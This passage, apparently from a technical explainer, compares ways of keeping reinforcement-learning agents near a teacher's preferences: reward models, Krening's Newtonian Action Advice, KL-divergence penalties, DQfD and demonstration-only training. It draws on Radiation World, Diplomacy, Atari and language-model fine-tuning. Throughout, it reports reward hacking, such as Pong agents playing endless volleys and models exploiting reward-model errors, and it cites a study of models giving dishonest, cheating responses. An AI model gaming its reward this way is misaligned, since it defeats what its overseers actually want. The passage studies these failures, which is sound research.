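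The agents with early feedback did badly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers attributed this to the agent's behaviour changing as it learns, which means early clips capture only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learns much more from these clips about missing the ball than about beating the opponent.

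The test separates who sets the reward from when they set it. Once a reward model stops changing, it is a fixed reward function, even if it was trained only on the teacher's judgements. The agent can then reach situations the teacher never judged, where the model may be wrong. The language models' over-optimised summaries arose in a similar way.

If feedback continues, the teacher has a chance to correct this, even without having foreseen it. An agent that starts playing endless volleys will produce clips of them, and a teacher who recognises the problem can prefer clips in which the agent scores. But the correction can arrive late, because Christiano and colleagues asked for judgements less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the amount of training doubled. An agent that changed its behaviour near the end would therefore receive little feedback on the change.

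Short clips may also miss the behaviour that matters. A two-second clip of Pong might show part of a volley but not that the volley never ends. In Radiation World, a clip of the agent beside the leak would be enough for the cautious teacher to judge, but a teacher who cared about how long the whole rescue took would need to see more.

Demonstrations can supplement the comparisons. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined the two in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and their agents did better than imitation alone in seven of nine games. They still found reward hacking, in which the agent scores well under the reward model by behaving in ways people don't want. Using a learned reward only near the end of training, as DeepSeek did with R1, limits how long an agent can exploit the reward's mistakes.

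### What happens after the teacher leaves

A TAMER or COACH agent that learns only from live feedback stops changing when the feedback stops. If it was taking the long route when the teacher left, it will still be taking it a thousand episodes later. This removes the drift that Krening described, but the agent also stops improving, much as it would if the manufacturer switched off learning.

An agent with a reward model can keep improving on its own. If the model has correctly learned that the teacher prefers the long route, the agent no longer has a reason to abandon that route, so the original return gap is gone. New gaps can appear wherever the model is wrong, and the agent may find them only after the teacher has left. Occasional new comparisons would reduce this risk, if the teacher is willing to keep answering questions after the agent seems fully trained.

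All three methods also protect less if the designer adds the researcher's original reward back. A manufacturer may well want to do this, since a robot housekeeper has to avoid breaking things as well as please its owner. In Radiation World, the agent would then still learn to take the short route unless the teacher's stored preference for the long route outweighed the two-point gap.

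## Holding the policy near what the teacher showed

A designer can keep the researcher's reward but limit how far the agent follows it. An anchor is a term or rule in training that keeps the policy near the teacher's behaviour even where other behaviour would earn more reward. Krening's method uses a strict anchor: the agent always follows the teacher's advice where it has any, and learns from reward everywhere else.

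### Newtonian Action Advice

Krening named the method after Newton's principle that a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. An instruction such as "right" pushes the agent in that direction, and a setting she calls friction determines how long the push lasts. At each step, the agent applies four rules:

1. If the teacher has just given advice, store it for the current state in place of any older advice, and take the advised action.
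2. Keep taking that action for a set number of steps, S, unless the teacher says something new. Store it for each state along the way that has no advice yet.
3. After that, follow the stored advice in any state that has some.
4. In all other states, let Bayesian Q-learning choose the action.

The agent updates its Q-values from the reward throughout, but those values affect its behaviour only in states without advice. The teacher's instructions become parts of the policy that only the teacher can change.

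The designer sets S by multiplying the desired seconds between instructions by the agent's steps per second. Krening suggests starting with 2 to 8 seconds. If the agent takes two steps a second and the designer chooses an interval of 2.5 seconds, S is 5.

### What persistence adds and costs

Krening set S to 5 for both routes in Radiation World. Two instructions, "down" and "right", were enough for the 102-point route, and four were enough for the 100-point route. The agent took the advised route from the first episode in both cases. Without persistence, the teacher would have had to say "down" five times and "right" five times for the 102-point route.

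Krening also ran simulations in which the teacher had advice for every square but gave it on only some steps. With an S of 1, agents earned more reward and finished in fewer steps as the share of steps with advice rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Even at 20%, the agent learned faster than a Policy Shaping agent that received critique on 98% of its steps.

Longer persistence had mixed results. When the simulated teacher gave advice on 20% of steps, agents with an S of 5 did better at first than agents with an S of 1, but later earned less reward and took longer. Because advice persisted longer, the agents sometimes extended it to squares next to walls, stored it there, and then kept walking into the wall. The simulated teacher gave advice too rarely to correct this for many episodes.

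Krening argues that a person would quickly step in. That is likely if the person is watching, since an agent stuck against a wall is easy to notice. The novices who preferred this agent to Policy Shaping were there to correct it. But if the teacher misses a bad entry, it stays in the agent's memory after the lesson, and the reward can't remove it.

### Mistaken advice and exact states

The rule that keeps the agent following a teacher's preference applies even when the teacher is mistaken. If someone confuses left and right, the agent repeats the wrong move in that state until the person gives different advice. The algorithm has no step for cancelling advice and letting Q-learning choose the move in that state again.

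One mistaken word of advice can also be stored for several squares. In Krening's pseudocode, a correction replaces the stored advice only on the square where the teacher gives it. The agent keeps following the correction across the next squares, but any old advice stored there remains for later episodes.

Storing advice by state also requires the state to include whatever the advice depends on. On the long route, the agent steps left to reach the injured man and then goes back across the same square. The teacher wants "left" on that square before the rescue and "right" after it. If the state recorded only the agent's position, the stored advice would send the agent back and forth between two squares.

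Small grids suit this kind of storage because the agent often returns to exactly the same state. A household robot with a camera would almost never see the same image twice, so it would need to recognise when a new situation resembles an old one.

The agent still maximises reward in states the teacher never covered. If the teacher said only "right" on the first square and S were 1, the agent would take one step away from the leak and choose the rest of its route by Q-value. It could then turn back towards the radiation wherever that saved steps.

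### A penalty for moving away

A softer anchor lets the reward compete with the teacher's behaviour. The designer first trains a reference policy to imitate the teacher, then subtracts a penalty as the agent's policy π moves away from it:

objective = expected return − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far language models had moved during reward training. The coefficient β sets how many points of return are subtracted for each unit of divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes return minus this penalty as the typical objective for training language models on human preferences. The reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the policy might exploit errors in the reward model.

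The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Suppose a route has return R, probability q under the reference and probability p under the new policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one route to another cannot raise the objective, so R − β ln(p/q) must be the same for every route. Rearranging gives

p is proportional to q × e^(R/β)

Entropy regularisation is the special case in which the reference chooses at random.

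A hypothetical teacher takes the long route in 95% of demonstrations and the short route in 5%. The short route earns two points more reward, which multiplies its odds by e^(2/β).

| β | Odds of the short route multiply by | Share of short routes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 13% | 100.25 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 28% | 100.56 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 74% | 101.48 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.9% | 102.00 |

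If β stays constant, the policy stops drifting at these shares, however long the agent trains. Drift can continue all the way to the optimal policy if the imitation weight decays to zero.

The final drift depends on the return gap divided by β. With β at 1, the agent takes the short route in 28% of episodes if the gap is two points, but would take it in 99.9% if the gap were ten. The teacher's preferences therefore survive better when following them gives up less return. Consistent demonstrations also reduce drift. If the teacher had taken the short route only once in a thousand demonstrations, then with β at 0.5 the agent would take it in 5% of episodes instead of 74%.

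As with entropy regularisation, the agent takes a random mixture of the two routes. With β at 1, it would carry the injured man past the leak in more than a quarter of its rescues.

### Human-like play in Diplomacy

Researchers at Meta and their colleagues tested this kind of penalty in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players give their orders at the same time and usually need support from others to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. A player's score depends on how many centres they hold, and seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

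Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a policy to imitate human games and used it as the reference. On each turn, their program searched for good orders, with a penalty for departing from the reference. The weight of this penalty, which they call λ, serves the same purpose as β. They measured how often the program's top choice matched human orders in 226 games, and how well the program scored against six copies of the imitation policy.

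With λ at 0.1, the program matched human orders about as often as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Two earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

The same paper qualifies McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's earlier finding that adding a tree search to the chess model Maia made it worse at predicting human moves. When Jacob and colleagues kept the search closer to Maia's own predictions, its accuracy at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. With the loosest setting they tried, it fell to 52.4%.

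Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the penalty to training itself. Their program, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, and the human reference stayed the same throughout. It modelled other players as staying close to human habits but used a low λ for most of its own moves. One version, Diplodocus-Low, trained with a wider range of λ values than Diplodocus-High, including much weaker penalties.

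Another program, DNVI, started from human play and then learned by self-play without a penalty for moving away from it. That makes it a more direct test of drift than the Go and chess comparisons. DNVI moved away from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High continued to predict human moves well and greatly improved its score.

Four programs played 50 games each in a 200-game tournament, with one program and six people in every game. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games.

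| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from a random start | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament alone doesn't clearly show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is stronger. It does show that an agent can stay near human play and get strong results. In a separate comparison against a pool of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 15% for DNVI.

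Three expert players then reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like player and a version of Diplodocus as the partner they would most like to have. But the expert who called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless" would have liked working with it least. Another said the program often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined.

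Diplomacy also suits an anchor well. An agent that understands human habits can cooperate better and score more, whereas the cautious route in Radiation World simply scores two points lower. The reference policy also came from a large collection of human games, which a single teacher could not supply.

### When divergence penalties fail

Developers of language models usually choose a small β, and *ARMOR* (2026) describes 0.1 or less as standard. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty covers the whole response, then a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 22,000. The same factor appears in the last row of the Radiation World table, where the teacher's route almost disappears. In the *ARMOR* experiments, raising β to 1 penalised all departures alike, including useful ones. The paper concludes that the penalty could not keep training stable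 while still allowing further improvement.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that developers keep the penalty weak because a policy can approach the maximum return only if it can move far from the reference. That freedom also lets the policy move in bad directions, and the penalty pulls it back strongly only after the best responses have become extremely rare. In Radiation World, a designer who wants an average return of 101.9 needs a β of about 0.34, at which the agent takes the short route 95% of the time and the teacher's route 5%.

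Some training methods also use reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference and continue training from there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the optimal policy after k stages with the same β is the same as after a single stage with β/k. If training in the example started from the demonstrations and kept β at 2, the short route's share would be 13% after the first stage, 28% after the second, 74% after the fourth and 99.9% after the tenth.

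In the paper's experiments, resets led to a higher true reward than one long stage, although the reward model's scores were similar. Resets can therefore help a developer worried about errors in the reward model. But for a teacher who wants the long route, each reset leaves the existing drift in place and allows more.

The usual penalty averages over what the new policy does. Replacing it with the forward KL divergence, which averages over what the reference does, also changes the outcome. With β at 0.2, the agent would take the long route in about 9% of episodes instead of 0.1%. But with β at 1, it would take the short route in 55% of episodes, compared with 28% under the usual penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the forward version also lets one strategy take over when the return gap is large enough relative to β. In the example, the paper's bound guarantees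 that the agent takes the short route in at least 99% of episodes once the gap is 95 times β. Under the usual penalty, the agent reaches 99% when the gap is about 7.5 times β.

A penalty can also hold the policy too close to the reference. *CARE-RFT* (2026) notes that the usual penalty has no upper limit when the reference gives an action almost no probability, so it can outweigh any reward for trying something new. This is useful if the teacher never lets the agent enter the radioactive pit, but not if a developer wants a language model to find new ways of reasoning. In the paper's tests, models improved more on mathematics without the penalty, though the penalty helped preserve their factual accuracy.

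How well the penalty works depends largely on the quality of the reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves useful variety if the starting model is already capable but hinders learning if it is weak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when the reward is flawed, staying close to a poor reference limits performance, while loosening the penalty lets the agent exploit the flaws. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 lowered a model's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. It also kept training from reducing cheating, as it otherwise did, because the penalty held the model to its starting mixture of honest and dishonest responses.

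In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse mathematically how rare but enormous errors in the reward cause a different failure. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points to a response that the reference produces once in a million tries. A policy that produces it once in a thousand gains about 10 points on average, yet its KL divergence rises by less than 0.01. If such extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference. With lighter tails, loosening the KL penalty does lead to better policies. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, so the danger they describe is more relevant to future rewards than to current ones.

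The penalty can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that one way of calculating the penalty's effect on training does not enforce it at all. A developer who used this method might wrongly believe that the penalty was keeping the policy near what the teacher showed.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and that a penalty weight β of just 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty that small would barely change the optimal policy, so it probably helped by stabilizing training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, and found good policies far from the reference without any penalty. This removes the need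 for the penalty when the only worry is that the reward model overrates responses, but it wouldn't help a teacher whose preference the reward leaves out.

### Imitation losses that never decay

A designer can also keep the demonstrations themselves in training. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced DQfD, which stores human demonstrations permanently and overwrites only the agent's own experience. In each demonstrated state, it adds this loss to the usual Q-learning loss:

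highest value of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

The margin is 0.8 for every action except the demonstrated one, for which it is zero. The loss is therefore zero only when the demonstrated action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least 0.8. The loss has a weight of 1 throughout training.

On the first square of Radiation World, with "right" demonstrated and accurate Q-values, the loss would be 102 + 0.8 − 100 = 2.8. Reducing this loss would lower the value of "down" and raise the value of "right", while training on the reward would move both back towards their true values. Ignoring the algorithm's other terms, an agent that trained equally often on the demonstrated step and on its own attempts at "down" would settle on 101.5 for "down" and 100.5 for "right", so it would still take the short route. To prefer "right", it would have to train on the demonstrated step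 more than three times as often as on its attempts at "down". A permanent weight on the loss limits the reward's influence, but doesn't guarantee that the teacher's choice gets the highest value.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve demonstrations of each game by a human player. DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 games, while an agent that only imitated did worse than the demonstrator in every game. In the first million steps, DQfD outscored a similar agent trained without demonstrations in 41 games.

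These results measure only score, and Hester and colleagues left the comparison of human and agent behaviour for future work. The game Road Runner gives some reason to doubt that the agent stayed close to human play. Agents typically find a way to score in it that differs greatly from how humans play. DQfD learned faster than the agent without demonstrations for 36 million steps and then matched it, and it also beat the human's best score of 20,200. It may well have found the same exploit. The imitation loss applied only to the 5,574 steps the human had recorded, so the agent was free to do something else in states the human never reached.

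A permanent imitation loss can also raise the return, as Goecks and colleagues found when they trained a simulated spacecraft to land. Their agent averaged 261.80 points with the loss and −105.65 without it. Without the loss, the agent learned well for a few hundred thousand steps and then deteriorated, with several sudden collapses. They ran each version only three times, and the results without the loss varied widely. Since the demonstrators' preference for a safe landing matched the reward, the loss mainly prevented forgetting and didn't have to preserve a preference that conflicted with the reward.

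### Leaving out the reward

If the reward causes the drift, a developer can drop the reward. Borovikov, Harder and colleagues (2019) did this at the games company Electronic Arts, in *Towards Interactive Training of Non-Player Characters in Video Games*. They wanted game designers to create computer-controlled characters by showing them how to behave, and they aimed to preserve each designer's style rather than maximise a score.

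The designer watches a character play and takes control whenever its behaviour needs correcting. Each demonstration becomes a separate model, and the character consults the newest one first. If that model has no example that matches the current situation, the character tries the next newest, and so on. If none match, it uses a fallback rule, such as standing still. A new demonstration therefore overrides an old one wherever both apply, much as new advice does in Krening's method.

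Borovikov and colleagues also deal with states that never repeat exactly. Each model first searches for a close match to the current situation, including the character's last few actions, and accepts rougher matches if it finds none. In a shooting game, for example, it can group distances into ranges such as "too far to aim". Including recent actions helps the character reproduce a designer's style, but matches that are too rough can make it copy an action from an unrelated situation.

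In a first-person shooter, about 40 seconds of teaching was enough for a character to follow and attack an opponent most of the time without extra rules, though the researchers measured how often the model produced an action, not how well the character fought. In a simpler spacecraft-landing game, their agent did much better than random play, but the average skill of its human teachers limited its performance. In a similar landing task, Goecks and colleagues found that an agent trained by imitation alone averaged −48.83 points, while one that also learned from reward averaged 261.80.

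### Choosing between the anchors

The methods differ in how they handle the teacher's wishes, the teacher's mistakes and unfamiliar situations. The comparison below uses the teacher who prefers the long route in Radiation World.

| Method | Return given up per rescue | A teacher's mistake | A state the teacher never covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian Action Advice | 2 points | Stays until the teacher replaces it | Reward decides |
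| Divergence penalty, β at 1 | 1.44 points on average | Shrinks if it costs enough return | The reference guesses, and reward adjusts the guess |
| DQfD | Up to 2 points | Competes with the reward | Reward decides, with some influence from similar demonstrations |
| Demonstrations only | 2 points, plus any copying errors | Stays until a newer demonstration overrides it | A rough match or the fallback rule |

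Of these methods, only the divergence penalty explicitly penalizes the agent for departing from the teacher, so the agent can correct mistakes that lose many points while mostly keeping preferences that lose few. With β at 2, the agent would keep the long route in 87% of episodes. If the teacher's usual route instead contained a blunder that lost 20 points, the agent would avoid it 99.9% of the time. But it would override a sincere preference that lost 20 points just as often.

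A teacher whose preference lowers the agent's reward is therefore better off with stored advice, as long as someone remains available to correct it. If a wall later blocked the long route, an agent with stored advice would get stuck, as would one trained with TAMER. An agent still learning with a divergence penalty would eventually find that "right" no longer led to a rescue and switch to the short route past the leak.
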